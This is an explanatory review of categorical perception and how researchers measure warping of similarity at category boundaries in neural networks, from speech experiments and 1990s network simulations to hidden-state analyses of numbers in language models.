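# Invariant categorical structure in neural network representations

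## What is categorical perception, and what would it be in a neural network?

Categorical perception is the tendency of people and some other animals to tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they belong to the same category, even if the physical difference is the same size. Psychologists first described the effect in speech, and later in colour, faces and music. Researchers have looked for it in artificial neural networks since the 1970s. In a network, the effect would be a larger difference in internal activity between two inputs when a category boundary separates them, even if the inputs themselves differ by the same amount.

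### The speech experiments

The effect was discovered through work on synthetic speech. In the 1950s Alvin Liberman and his co-workers at Haskins Laboratories, an American institute for speech research, were trying to find out which acoustic details make a listener hear one consonant rather than another. According to Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy*, they found that these cues vary widely with the neighbouring sounds. Listeners handle this variation by sorting sounds into categories, so they hear many acoustically different sounds as b.

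In 1957 Liberman, Harris, Hoffman and Griffith asked whether this sorting goes along with a difference in what listeners can tell apart. Given acoustic differences of similar size, can a listener better discriminate two sounds on opposite sides of a phoneme boundary than two sounds inside one phoneme? (A phoneme is one of the speech sounds that a language uses to keep its words apart.)

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, describe the stimuli as a continuum from /ba/ to /da/, a series that changes in small steps from one category to the other. The experimenters varied only the transition of the second formant, in even steps. A formant is a band of frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat makes louder. In the transition, at the start of a syllable, the second formant glides towards its value for the vowel. This glide is a cue to where the speaker closed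 the mouth, at the lips for b or with the tip of the tongue for d.

Experiments of this kind use two tasks. In identification, the listener hears one sound and names it. In discrimination, the listener compares sounds and says whether or how they differ. A common discrimination task is the ABX test, in which the listener hears two different sounds, A and B, then a sound X, and says whether X matches A or B.

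The acoustic steps were even, but the labels switched abruptly from b to d within a narrow stretch of the series. American listeners could also tell a /ba/ from a /da/ more reliably than they could tell apart two /ba/s that differed by just as much. They could still hear differences within a category, but these sound smaller than equal differences across the boundary. Researchers dispute how many of the later demonstrations hold up. McMurray argued in 2022 that many of them fail a strict test, as Cacioli (2026) notes in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*.

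Liberman and his co-workers explained the effect with a motor theory specific to speech, in which people perceive speech through learned associations between the sounds and the feel of producing them. According to this theory, people don't hear consonants halfway between b and d because they don't produce them. Later findings fit this explanation badly. Chinchillas, which never learn to talk, show the effect with human speech sounds. Musicians show it for intervals, on a continuum from a minor third through a major third to a perfect fourth. In speech, the effect depends partly on upbringing, since speakers of languages with different phonemes discriminate sounds best at different points along a continuum.

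Categorical perception has also been found in vision. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal list examples using colours from blue to green, rectangles that vary in brightness or size, and photographs morphed from Kennedy's face to Clinton's. The faces matter for the argument because the boundary between two people's faces has to be learned. In contrast, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, who built some of the early network simulations, thought that colour boundaries were mostly a product of evolution and that experience could modify them only a little.

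### Warping and invariant features

The change to the continuum in all these cases is called warping. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, explain it with wavelengths of light. Two yellows look more alike than a yellow and a green that are the same distance apart in wavelength, as if the continuum were compressed within each colour and stretched at the border. Warping can consist of compression, stretching, or both.

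Harnad and colleagues define categorical perception as a systematic departure from a logarithmic rule. Discrimination follows this rule along an ordinary scale of intensity, such as loudness. Equal steps in the logarithm of the intensity produce about equal steps in sensation, so a fixed physical step is easier to notice at the quiet end than at the loud end, even without categories. A difference in discriminability between two parts of a scale is therefore not enough to show categorical perception.

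Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, explains warping as a result of how we categorise. Category names are arbitrary, and the word "male" does not resemble a male chick. Someone learning to sort day-old chicks by sex must therefore find visible features that are the same across the males and differ in the females. Harnad calls such features invariants. In his account, categorising means picking out the invariants and disregarding the rest, and a learner who does this will come to treat members of one category as more alike than before.

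*Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) describes artificial textures for human experiments, and these make the idea exact. Each texture is composed of six small black-and-white patterns, of which *k* vary with the category and the other 6 − *k* are random. If *k* is 2, a learner can sort every texture correctly using those two patterns and ignore the other four. Two textures of the same category may differ in all four, and a learner who has stopped attending to them would find the textures more similar than an untrained observer does.

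### From a stimulus to a point in space

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is called the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights. The first layer receives the stimulus as numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say), the last layer outputs the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

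When a network processes a stimulus, each layer produces a list of activations. This list is the layer's representation of the stimulus, usually called a hidden state in language models. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, a list of four thousand numbers, an ordinary length in a language model, specifies a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but distances in it are just as easy to calculate. Each layer has its own space, so anyone making a claim about distances has to specify the layer.

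Two ways of measuring the distance are common. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the points. For two representations *x* and *y* it is

$$d_E(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Harnad and colleagues used it in 1991 on networks with as few as two hidden units. Cosine distance compares only the directions in which the two points lie, as seen from the origin, and disregards how far out they are:

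$$d_C(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a list, that is, its Euclidean distance from the origin.

Euclidean distance and cosine distance can differ on which stimuli are most similar. For example, three stimuli might produce the activations P = (3, 4), Q = (6, 8) and R = (4, 3) in a layer with two units. The Euclidean distance from P to Q is 5 and from P to R is about 1.4, so P is closer to R. But Q is P doubled, so the two lie in the same direction and the cosine distance between them is zero. The cosine distance from P to R is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, so P is closer to Q by this measure. A finding of warping is therefore more convincing when it holds under both measures.

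These pieces make it possible to adapt the human experiment to a network. To test identification, the experimenter records which label the network gives to each step of a continuum. Discrimination is harder to test because most networks have no output for "these two differ". Researchers instead measure the distance between the two representations, assuming that points further apart are easier to tell apart. This assumption is reasonable but not guaranteed. In a network without noise, any two inputs whose activations differ at all are distinguishable in principle, so distance measures how much the activity changes and is only a proxy for what an observer could report. Psychologists, by contrast, have the observers' reports and must infer the distances.

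### Why warping is a stronger claim than separability

Thériault and colleagues define categorical perception using three stimuli. Two of them, *a*₁ and *a*₂, belong to category A, and the third, *b*₁, belongs to category B. *a*₁ differs from *a*₂ exactly as much as it differs from *b*₁. Perception is categorical if *a*₁ nevertheless seems more different from *b*₁ than from *a*₂. In a network, the equivalent is that the representation of *a*₁ lies further from that of *b*₁ than from that of *a*₂.

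It is easy to mistake this for the claim that the network keeps the categories apart. Suppose that a layer represents six sounds on a continuum, the first three being /ba/ and the last three /da/, as points along a single line. One network has them at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Another has them at 1, 1.2, 1.4, 5.6, 5.8 and 6. The gaps between neighbours are then:

| Neighbouring sounds | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 (boundary) | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 |
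|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warped layer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. With the threshold at 3.5, it sorts all six sounds correctly in both layers, although only the layer in the lower row shows warping. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure the gaps. High accuracy is even weaker evidence of warping in a real network, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a linear classifier can usually separate a few dozen points into any two groups, including meaningless ones.

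Averages can mislead in a similar way. In the evenly spaced layer, the mean distance is 1.33 between two sounds of the same category and 3 between two sounds of different categories. The whole difference arises because sounds from opposite ends of the series are further apart to begin with, which is why the definition requires equal steps. Uniform magnification is not warping either, because a layer that doubled every gap in the upper row would increase the distance across the boundary by the same factor as all the others.

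Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, observe that machine learning work on classification has concentrated on finding a decision boundary, and that few studies deal with the ambiguity of the stimuli. For someone who wants correct labels, the two rows of the table are equally good on these six sounds. They would differ if the activations were noisy. A random error of 0.6 would push the third sound over the threshold in the evenly spaced layer but would not change any label in the warped one.

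### Two things that "invariance" can mean

In this literature the word "invariant" applies sometimes to a representation and sometimes to a border.

A representation is invariant when it stays the same across differences within a category. This usage follows from Harnad's invariants, since a layer that responded only to the features shared by all members of a category would give every member the same activations. In the six-sound example, complete invariance would put the three /ba/ sounds at 1 and the three /da/ sounds at 6. Compression within categories is partial invariance.

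A border is invariant when it stays in place while something else changes, such as the task, the labels or the model. In earlier animal research, experimenters trained pigeons to match colours to a few samples and found the hues at which the birds switched from one sample to another. When they repeated the training with different samples, the birds switched at similar hues. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) adapted this method to a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They trained new output layers on shifting sets of colours and report that the borders were largely invariant to the choice of training colours.

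A network can have either property without the other. It could learn to divide the six sounds after the second one and collapse each group to a point, then learn to do the same with a division after the fourth. Its representations would ignore differences within a category both times, but the border would have moved. Another network's border might stay between the third and fourth sounds through every retraining while the points representing the sounds remained evenly spaced.

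### Acquired and structural warping

Cacioli, an independent researcher who looked for larger gaps at category boundaries in language models, distinguishes two kinds of explanation for any layer that shows them.

On the acquired account, learning the categories causes the warping. The learner starts with a space in which distances reflect physical differences and receives feedback about which stimuli belong together. Learning to classify them correctly moves some points apart and others closer together. The main human evidence comes from experiments in which people learn new categories in the laboratory and then discriminate better across the new boundary.

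On the structural account, the warping comes from the format of the stimuli. Cacioli's example is written numbers. The steps from 8 to 9 and from 9 to 10 both raise the quantity by one, but the second also adds a digit. A system that reads digits therefore receives a jump in its input at 10, even if no one has taught it that one-digit and two-digit numbers belong to different categories, and the jump may persist in its hidden layers.

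If the warping is acquired by learning the categories, it should grow during learning and shift when a teacher redraws them. If it is structural, it should appear wherever the format changes abruptly, even in a system that cannot name the categories, and be absent at category boundaries where the format stays the same. For example, 21 and 23 degrees may fall on opposite sides of a boundary between cold and hot, but both numbers have two digits.

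In people, the two sources are hard to separate. Anyone who has learned colour words also has a retina whose receptors respond more to some wavelengths than to others, and anyone who has learned phonemes also has an inner ear that filters sound into bands. Cacioli considers the separation straightforward in artificial networks, where every activation can be inspected. This is most true of small networks that an experimenter trains from scratch, controlling the labels and the input format separately. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text in which numbers with more digits are also used differently as words, so the effects of input format and past learning are mixed there too.

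## How is the warping of similarity measured?

Researchers must show that a gap at a category boundary exists, and is larger than the stimuli alone would produce, before they can argue about its cause. They can measure distances between neighbours on a continuum, compare distances within and between categories, or test the distances between all pairs of stimuli against the predictions of rival hypotheses.

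### Neighbours on a continuum

The method closest to the speech experiments measures the distances between neighbouring stimuli. The experimenter feeds the network a continuum of *n* stimuli, records one layer's activations for each, and calculates the distance between each stimulus's activations and the next's. If the layer warps the continuum, the curve of these *n* − 1 distances peaks where the network's label changes.

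Making the continuum is the hard part, because averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 puts one digit on top of the other instead of producing a shape halfway between them. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. They moved in even steps from one digit's list to another's and rebuilt an image at each step, which gave a smooth morph.

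A single continuum may be atypical, so they also averaged over many. They started with 4,500 pairs of digits and kept a continuum only if the network's probabilities for its two digits added up to more than 0.95 throughout. This removed morphs that passed through a third digit. They also dropped continua with a boundary too near one end, which left 1,650. The average therefore describes digits that morph cleanly into each other and may not hold for other pairs. Before averaging, they lined up the curves at the point where the network gives both digits equal probability, because averaging peaks at different positions would flatten them into a low hump.

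Cacioli reduces the curve to one number by dividing the distance across the boundary by the mean of the other neighbour distances. The baseline for this ratio depends on the spacing of the stimuli. For example, if a layer placed the whole numbers from 4 to 20 on a perfect logarithmic scale, with no warping, the ratio for the step from 9 to 10 would be 1.05 rather than 1.

This method most often fails because the steps between images are uneven. Equal steps in an autoencoder's latent space may not produce equal changes in the image. If two adjacent images differ more than the others, their representations will usually differ more too. If this happens near the category boundary, the resulting peak in the difference between representations will look like warping.

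### The categoricality index

A continuum is only one path through a layer's space. To describe the layer as a whole, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use a categoricality index. They take labelled stimuli that the network did not see in training, draw 1,000 pairs from the same category and 1,000 pairs from different categories, and calculate the distance in each pair. The index is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ:

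$$K = \max_d \left| F_W(d) - F_B(d) \right|.$$

Here *F*<sub>W</sub>(*d*) is the share of within-category pairs that are at most *d* apart, and *F*<sub>B</sub>(*d*) is the corresponding share for between-category pairs. *K* is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if every within-category pair is closer together than every between-category pair.

The six sounds from the last section show how to calculate *K*. In the evenly spaced layer, with the sounds at 1 to 6, all six within-category pairs are at most 2 apart, but only three of the nine between-category pairs are. The difference in shares is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. No other value of *d* gives a larger difference, so *K* is 0.67 in this layer. In the warped layer, *K* is 1.

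A layer with no warping can have an index of 0.67, because the index doesn't compare equal physical steps and will be high for any categories whose members already resemble each other in the input. The usual mistake is to treat its value as the amount of warping. A rise in the index after training is better evidence of warping.

The index also reaches its maximum of 1 once the two distributions no longer overlap, however far apart they are. If the six sounds lay at 1, 1.2, 1.4, 2, 2.2 and 2.4, *K* would again be 1, although the gap at the boundary would be only 0.6 instead of 4.2.

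Mehrer and colleagues used a simpler index in 2020, which subtracts the mean within-category distance from the mean between-category distance and divides the result by the sum of the two means. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal object that means ignore the spread. Suppose that in each of two layers, the mean distance is 1 within categories and 2 between them. The simpler index is 1/3 for both layers. If all the distances in one layer are within 0.1 of their respective means, every between-category distance exceeds every within-category distance, and *K* is 1. If the distances in the other layer are spread evenly from 0 to 2 within categories and from 1 to 3 between them, the two ranges overlap and *K* is 0.5.

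### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis uses all pairs of stimuli and takes into account how far apart the stimuli are to begin with. It starts from a dissimilarity matrix, a table of the distances between the representations of each pair.

Cacioli's study of numbers in language models, for example, placed each whole number from 4 to 20 in four sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Averaging the four hidden states for each number reduced the effect of any one sentence's wording. The 17 numbers form 136 pairs, so each layer of each model yields 136 distances.

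The next step is to write down what the distances should be under each hypothesis. For two numbers *x*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>j</sub>, let *B*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the pair crosses the category boundary and 0 if it doesn't. The three most important predictions are

$$\text{continuous: } d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j|$$

$$\text{additive: } d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| + \lambda B_{ij}$$

$$\text{multiplicative: } d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j|\,(1 + \gamma B_{ij}).$$

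The continuous model uses a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios are equal distances, and has no boundary. The additive model adds the same constant, λ, to the distance between every pair that crosses the boundary. The multiplicative model increases those distances in proportion to their length, so the distance grows most for pairs that were already far apart.

The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 11 are enough to see the difference. With natural logarithms, the continuous model puts neighbours 0.118, 0.105 and 0.095 apart, a steady decrease with no trace of the second digit. An additive boost of 1 raises the middle distance to 1.105 and leaves the other two alone. For all six pairs the predictions are:

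| Pair | Crosses the boundary? | Continuous | Additive (λ = 1) | Multiplicative (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | no | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 9 and 10 | yes | 0.105 | 1.105 | 0.211 |
| 8 and 9 | no | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 9 and 11 | yes | 0.201 | 1.201 | 0.401 |
| 8 and 10 | yes | 0.223 | 1.223 | 0.446 |
| 8 and 11 | yes | 0.318 | 1.318 | 0.637 |

Cacioli compared each prediction with the measured matrix using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every distance with its rank, from smallest to largest, and then correlates the ranks. Using only the order of the distances is an advantage because distances between hidden states have no natural unit and there is no reason to expect them to be proportional to logarithms.

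A rank correlation also discards a lot of information. The additive and multiplicative columns contain very different numbers in the same order, so a rank correlation can't distinguish them on these four stimuli. The two models order pairs differently only over a wider range of stimuli. With γ at 1, the multiplicative model keeps 4 and 9 further apart than 9 and 10, while the additive model with λ at 1 does the opposite.

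The continuous and additive columns differ only in the order of the pairs 8–9 and 9–10, and their rank correlation is 0.94. Any layer that fits one well will therefore fit the other nearly as well. A high correlation with the additive model is weak evidence for a boundary, so the relevant measure is how much better the additive model fits than the continuous one.

Cacioli fixed λ at 1 instead of fitting it to the data, which prevents the additive model from winning merely because it has a number to tune. But between 4 and 20, the largest distance within a category is 0.81, from 4 to 9. A boost of 1 therefore ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that doesn't. A boost of 10 would produce the same ranks, so the comparison can't measure how strong the warping is. It can also miss weak warping, because a layer with a very small boost would rank the pairs almost as the continuous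 model does, and the continuous model would win.

Each number occurs in 16 of the 136 pairs, so the distances are not independent and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. Cacioli instead used a Mantel permutation test, which shuffles the names of the stimuli in one matrix, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this 10,000 times to see how often a shuffled matrix fits as well as the real one. This tests whether a model fits better than chance, but not whether the additive model fits better than the continuous one. In a layer with plain logarithmic spacing, both would probably pass.

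Regression is a more direct way to find out what the boundary adds, and it uses the sizes of the distances as well as their order. Cacioli first predicted the measured distances *D*<sub>ij</sub> from logarithmic distance alone, then added the boundary as a second predictor:

$$D_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 |\log x_i - \log x_j| + \beta_2 B_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The βs are constants that the regression estimates, and ε is the remaining error. *R*² is the share of the variance in the distances that the predictors explain. The increase in *R*² from the first step to the second is the additional share that the boundary explains.

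If a layer's distances matched the additive column of the table exactly, logarithmic distance alone would explain 51% of the variance. It would explain this much even though the boundary causes most of the differences in that column, because pairs that cross the boundary also tend to be further apart. Adding the boundary would explain the remaining 49%. The first step attributes all the variance that the two predictors share to logarithmic distance, which makes the test of the boundary conservative.

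Regression can still find a boundary that isn't there. It assumes that measured distance is linear in logarithmic distance. If the true relation is curved, the boundary term may capture part of the curvature, because pairs that cross the boundary are farther apart on average. Cacioli also tested the added term with an ordinary *F* test, which treats the 136 distances as independent, so the very small *p*-values are weaker evidence than they appear.

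### Four controls

**Distance in the raw input.** Experimenters check whether the steps of a continuum are even by calculating the same neighbour distances on the raw stimuli. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal needed this check for a morph between dogs and cats. The images changed most where a tongue appeared, and the distances in the first layers peaked there too. The tongue had little effect on distances in deeper layers. Without the input distances, someone might have mistaken the early peak for a category effect or for evidence that the first layers misplaced the category boundary.

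With written numbers, the raw input is harder to use as a control. According to the structural account, the jump from one character to two causes the warping, so subtracting that jump would remove the effect under study.

**An untrained network.** A network with random weights already distorts distances. Many units apply a function that is steep in the middle of its range and flat at both ends, so they can stretch the middle of a continuum, which is where experimenters tend to put the boundary. Running the same stimuli through an untrained network of the same design shows how much of a peak comes from the design alone, and gives the categoricality index a baseline. This comparison can't show that learning these particular categories mattered, since training on any other task would also change the weights. Testing that requires a comparison network trained on the same stimuli with different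 labels.

In a **false boundary** control, the experimenter repeats the analysis as if there were a category boundary at an arbitrary point. Cacioli tested false boundaries at 15, using the numbers from 11 to 19, and at 150, using numbers from 130 to 170. If the additive model also fit best at these points, its success at 10 would only show that representations of numbers are unevenly spaced in general, or that the additive formula suits the curvature of the space.

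The match is imperfect because the numbers from 11 to 19 cover a much narrower range than those from 4 to 20, which makes curvature harder to detect. A false boundary at 15 also can't rule out an effect of round numbers. A boundary at 20 or 30 would be a better test of that, because the tens digit changes there but the number of digits doesn't.

**Cosine and Euclidean distance.** The same movement changes cosine distance more when the points are near the origin. The points (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1 apart in Euclidean distance, and so are (10, 0) and (10, 1), but the cosine distance is 0.29 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second. A layer whose activations are small near the category boundary could therefore show a peak in cosine distance there even if the points don't move further. The weakness of Euclidean distance is that it grows when all the activations grow. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal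 chose cosine distance because it makes layers with different numbers of units easier to compare, and they mention that measures that include the strength of the activity remain to be tried. Cacioli calculated both cosine and Euclidean distance.

### McMurray's criticism

All of these measurements are interpreted by analogy with an effect in human perception, and the evidence for that effect is disputed. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, argues that the effect in speech is an artefact of the experimental tasks. Researchers define the effect as a relation between identification and discrimination. Discrimination doesn't seem to require categories, so when researchers found that it followed the categories anyway, they concluded that listeners perceive speech only in terms of categories. According to McMurray, fifty years of further work have refuted the strongest versions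 of this claim and produced little strong evidence for any version. On this view, listeners encode sound largely continuously and keep the fine detail, which makes them more flexible.

The relation between the two tasks can be made exact. Suppose that a listener in an ABX test can compare only labels. Pollack and Pisoni, in *On the comparison between identification and discrimination tests in speech perception*, call this the extreme assumption and use it to convert identification scores into predicted discrimination scores. Let the listener label sound A as b with probability *p* and sound B as b with probability *q*, label X afresh, and guess whenever A and B get the same label. The expected share of correct answers is then

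$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (p - q)^2\right].$$

If the listener labels A as "b" 95% of the time and B as "b" only 5% of the time, the predicted discrimination accuracy is 90.5%. If the figures are 95% and 85%, it is 50.5%, barely better than guessing.

There is some confusion about what result would support categorical perception. Cacioli describes McMurray's strict test as requiring observed discrimination to exceed what identification predicts. The classical criterion is nearly the reverse. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* describes perception as categorical when identification predicts discrimination. A listener who discriminates better than predicted must be hearing something besides the labels. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal note that listeners in experiments have always done better than predicted.

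If listeners beat the prediction from labels inside categories, they have kept detail that the labels leave out, which counts against the strict theory. If they beat it by more at the boundary than elsewhere, sounds there are easier to tell apart than labels alone can explain, which would be evidence of warping. If they only match it, the peak at the boundary could come from comparing labels, with no change in how anything sounds.

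*Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* (Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper co-authored by McMurray, explains how the task could create the peak. In an ABX test, the listener has to remember A and B until X arrives. The memory of a sound fades quickly, but a label such as "b" is easy to keep, so the listener compares labels. The evidence for this is quite strong. In 2003, Schouten and colleagues gave listeners the same sounds in several tasks, and discrimination within categories improved as the demands on memory fell. In the least demanding task, discrimination was good everywhere and unrelated to the boundary. Longer pauses between the sounds made the results more categorical. In 2009, Roberson and colleagues showed colour samples side by side, so nobody had to remember them, and the peak disappeared.

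These results are stronger evidence against warping than the excess over the prediction. Warping need not compress a category completely, so listeners may still hear differences within it. A flat curve is harder to reconcile with warping because it has no peak for warping to explain.

### What a direct look at the geometry can settle

Cacioli replies that McMurray's test was designed for systems whose representations nobody can observe. In a network, researchers can measure the distances between representations directly. Cacioli concludes that larger distances at a boundary are themselves evidence of categorical structure, even in a model that cannot label the categories.

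This reply answers the memory problem, because calculating the distance between two recorded lists of activations doesn't require remembering anything, so no label can stand in for a faded memory of a sound. The reply also fits with much of what McMurray says about encoding. A layer can put 9 and 10 unusually far apart and still keep 7, 8 and 9 distinct, so warping doesn't imply that the fine detail is lost.

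But the reply replaces a question about behaviour with one about geometry. Best and Goldstone (2019), in *Bias to (and away from) the Extreme*, describe perceptual warping as the most popular explanation of the behavioural effect. Finding warping in a network therefore establishes the supposed cause, but does not show that the network discriminates better across the boundary as a result. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal expect better discrimination on the assumption that the layers trained for categorising are reused when the system has to discriminate. If later layers did not use the warped distances, or corrected for them, the peak would not affect what the network does.

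Cacioli tried to test discrimination by asking language models which of two numbers is larger. Four of the six models were right at least 99.9% of the time, too often for an advantage at the boundary to show, and the other two performed at chance. Most of the models also lacked a clear identification curve at the boundary, so their discrimination could not be predicted from it. Under the rules fixed before the experiment, neither the accuracy tests nor McMurray's strict test could be evaluated. Cacioli proposes a harder task that mixes words and digits, such as asking whether "nine" or "12" is larger. If the models made enough errors on it, experimenters could check whether accuracy is higher for pairs that cross the boundary than for pairs the same logarithmic distance apart that don't. The strict test would still need models that can identify the categories.

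## Do networks trained to classify stretch similarity at category boundaries?

An experimenter who trains a network from scratch can measure distances before and after it receives category labels. Nearly all such experiments have found warping. Experiments on small networks in the 1990s show the conditions under which it appears, and later experiments on image classifiers show which layers have the strongest warping.

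### Short and long lines

In 1991 Harnad and colleagues trained networks on eight "lines" of different lengths, each presented as a pattern over eight input units. In a place code, line 4 activates only the fourth unit. In a thermometer code, it activates the first four. The code determines which lines are similar before training. Under the place code, any two lines differ in exactly two units, so line 4 is as different from line 5 as from line 8. Under the thermometer code, lines 4 and 5 differ in one unit and lines 4 and 8 in four. The experimenters also used two variants of each code, one in which some activity spills over to neighbouring units and one in which active units suppress their neighbours, for a total of six codes.

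Before introducing categories, they trained each network to reproduce its input as its output, a task called auto-association. This requires the hidden units to keep the lines distinct but doesn't favour any particular grouping of them. They recorded the Euclidean distance between the hidden activations for every pair of lines. Then they added an output unit and trained the same network to keep reproducing the lines and also sort lines 1 to 4 as "short" and lines 5 to 8 as "long". For each code, they trained 50 networks on auto-association and started ten categorisation runs from each.

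Strong warping appeared with all six codes. Comparing each network with its own earlier state removes any unevenness the input code had produced. The criterion was lenient, though, because an increase in between-category distances alone counted as an effect, and networks with many hidden units moved all the lines apart to some extent. In those networks, the evidence for warping is that distances grew more between categories than within them.

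Harnad and colleagues tested whether the effect came merely from squeezing eight inputs into a few hidden units, but it persisted with twelve hidden units. It also appeared, though smaller, when they stopped training as soon as a network separated the categories, so it didn't depend on long overtraining. The effect was much weaker, and absent for some codes, when they compared networks trained only on auto-association with different networks trained on both tasks. Part of the 1991 result may therefore depend on starting from a network that has already spread the lines out.

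They also left some lines, such as 3 and 6, out of the category training. These lines still moved the same way as the rest of their category, but only under the blurred codes.

### When the effect fails

Some of the 1991 networks never learned the categories, including most of those with two hidden units and many of those with place codes. In *Warping Similarity Space in Category Learning by BackProp Nets*, Tijsseling and Harnad (1997) investigated the conditions for the effect using a version of the task from *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (1995), with twelve lines in three categories. They used a network with three hidden units whose activations ranged from 0 to 1, so they could follow each line as a point moving inside a cube.

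The outcome depended on where auto-association had left the points. Under the thermometer codes, the points lay along the edges of the cube in order of line length. The categories were linearly separable, meaning that flat planes could divide them, but the points on either side of a boundary were close together. Category training pushed these points away from the plane, and the nearest ones moved most. The result was mainly stretching, with little compression.

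Under the place codes, the initial arrangement of the categories varied from run to run. If the categories were mixed together, points had to move across the cube to join their own group, which compressed the groups. If the categories already lay on opposite sides of the cube, training could only push them further apart. The networks often showed no significant effect at either extreme, and the effect was reliable only when the categories were close to separable at the start.

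Tijsseling and Harnad expect the same of people. Apples and cars are so easy to tell apart that learning their names should not change how they look. At the other extreme, if two kinds of stimuli are so confusable that training fails, no learning has occurred that could have an effect.

They also dispute the 1991 claim that networks "overshoot", warping the space more than accurate categorisation requires. They found no overshoot with thermometer codes. The disagreement may depend partly on what "requires" means. A network whose target outputs are 0 and 1 still has error to reduce after it classifies every line correctly, so training can keep moving the points.

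Their experiments with sixteen L-shaped figures are more informative about the cause of warping, because they divided the same figures into categories in three ways. With one large and two small categories, training stretched the distances between categories but compressed only one of the small ones. With four equal categories, training stretched the distances between categories and compressed those within them. The third set of categories was arbitrary and cut across the similarities among the figures. Only 30.8% of the networks learned it, and those that did showed stretching without compression. The figures' shapes alone can't explain these differences, although the network for four categories also had an extra hidden unit.

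### Relevant and irrelevant features

Thériault and colleagues studied how warping depends on the number of features that define a category. In their clearest simulation, each stimulus was a list of *N* features with values of −1 or 1. For *k* of these features, all members of category A had one value and all members of category B had the opposite one. The remaining features were random.

For example, let *N* be 20. If *k* is 16, two members of the same category differ in 2 features on average, and two members of different categories differ in 18. If *k* is 2, the averages are 9 and 11, so the categories are much harder to find without labels.

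They first trained an autoencoder on the stimuli, then used its weights to initialize a classifier, which they trained to 99% accuracy. When *k* was large, the distances hardly changed during classifier training because the autoencoder had already placed the categories far apart. As *k* fell, learning the categories stretched the distances between them more and compressed the distances within them more. At the lowest values of *k*, compression continued to increase but stretching weakened, because the classifier now used almost none of the dimensions along which the stimuli varied, so all the distances shrank.

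They also ran a simulation with textures like those in their human experiments, but the results are hard to interpret because their paper says in one place that the effect grew as *k* fell and in another that it grew as *k* rose.

Experiments on people have not confirmed the role of *k*. Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, taught volunteers to sort line drawings of fish into two categories. After training, the 35 who learned to sort them rated fish from different categories as 1.5 points more different than before on a nine-point scale, and fish from the same category as 1.2 points less different. The number of features that separated the categories did not significantly affect these changes, and an earlier experiment with textures had the same result. The fish experiment could have missed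 a moderate effect, because it had so few learners spread over four levels of difficulty.

Pérez-Gay and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, on the easiest set of fish drawings. The network first learned to reproduce the drawings, and this alone caused some warping. When the researchers introduced the labels, the distances within and between categories changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. They deliberately overfitted the network to a small set of drawings, so they present the result as a proof of concept. It provides little evidence about how such a network would represent new images.

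### From overlapping categories to handwritten digits

In these simulations every stimulus belonged clearly to one category, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal began with categories that overlap. Each stimulus was a single number drawn from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, centred on −0.5 and 0.5. Both had a standard deviation of 0.5, so even the best possible classifier would mislabel about 16% of the numbers.

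After training, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units represented neighboring numbers farther apart near 0, where the two categories are equally likely, than elsewhere. The numbers were evenly spaced, so this meets the strict definition of warping. But Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted the distances only for the trained network, so the stretching might come from the design of its units and not from learning.

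A second experiment, with two numbers per stimulus, makes this explanation less likely. It used units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it, and it followed the representation during training. The experimenters added random noise to the hidden activations and calculated which input would have produced each noisy state without noise. Where a layer stretches the input space, the same amount of noise corresponds to a smaller change in the input. Over 20 passes through the training data, the calculated inputs became less scattered near the boundary. They also scattered much less across the boundary than along it, which means that a small step towards the other category changes the activations more than an equally small step parallel to the boundary.

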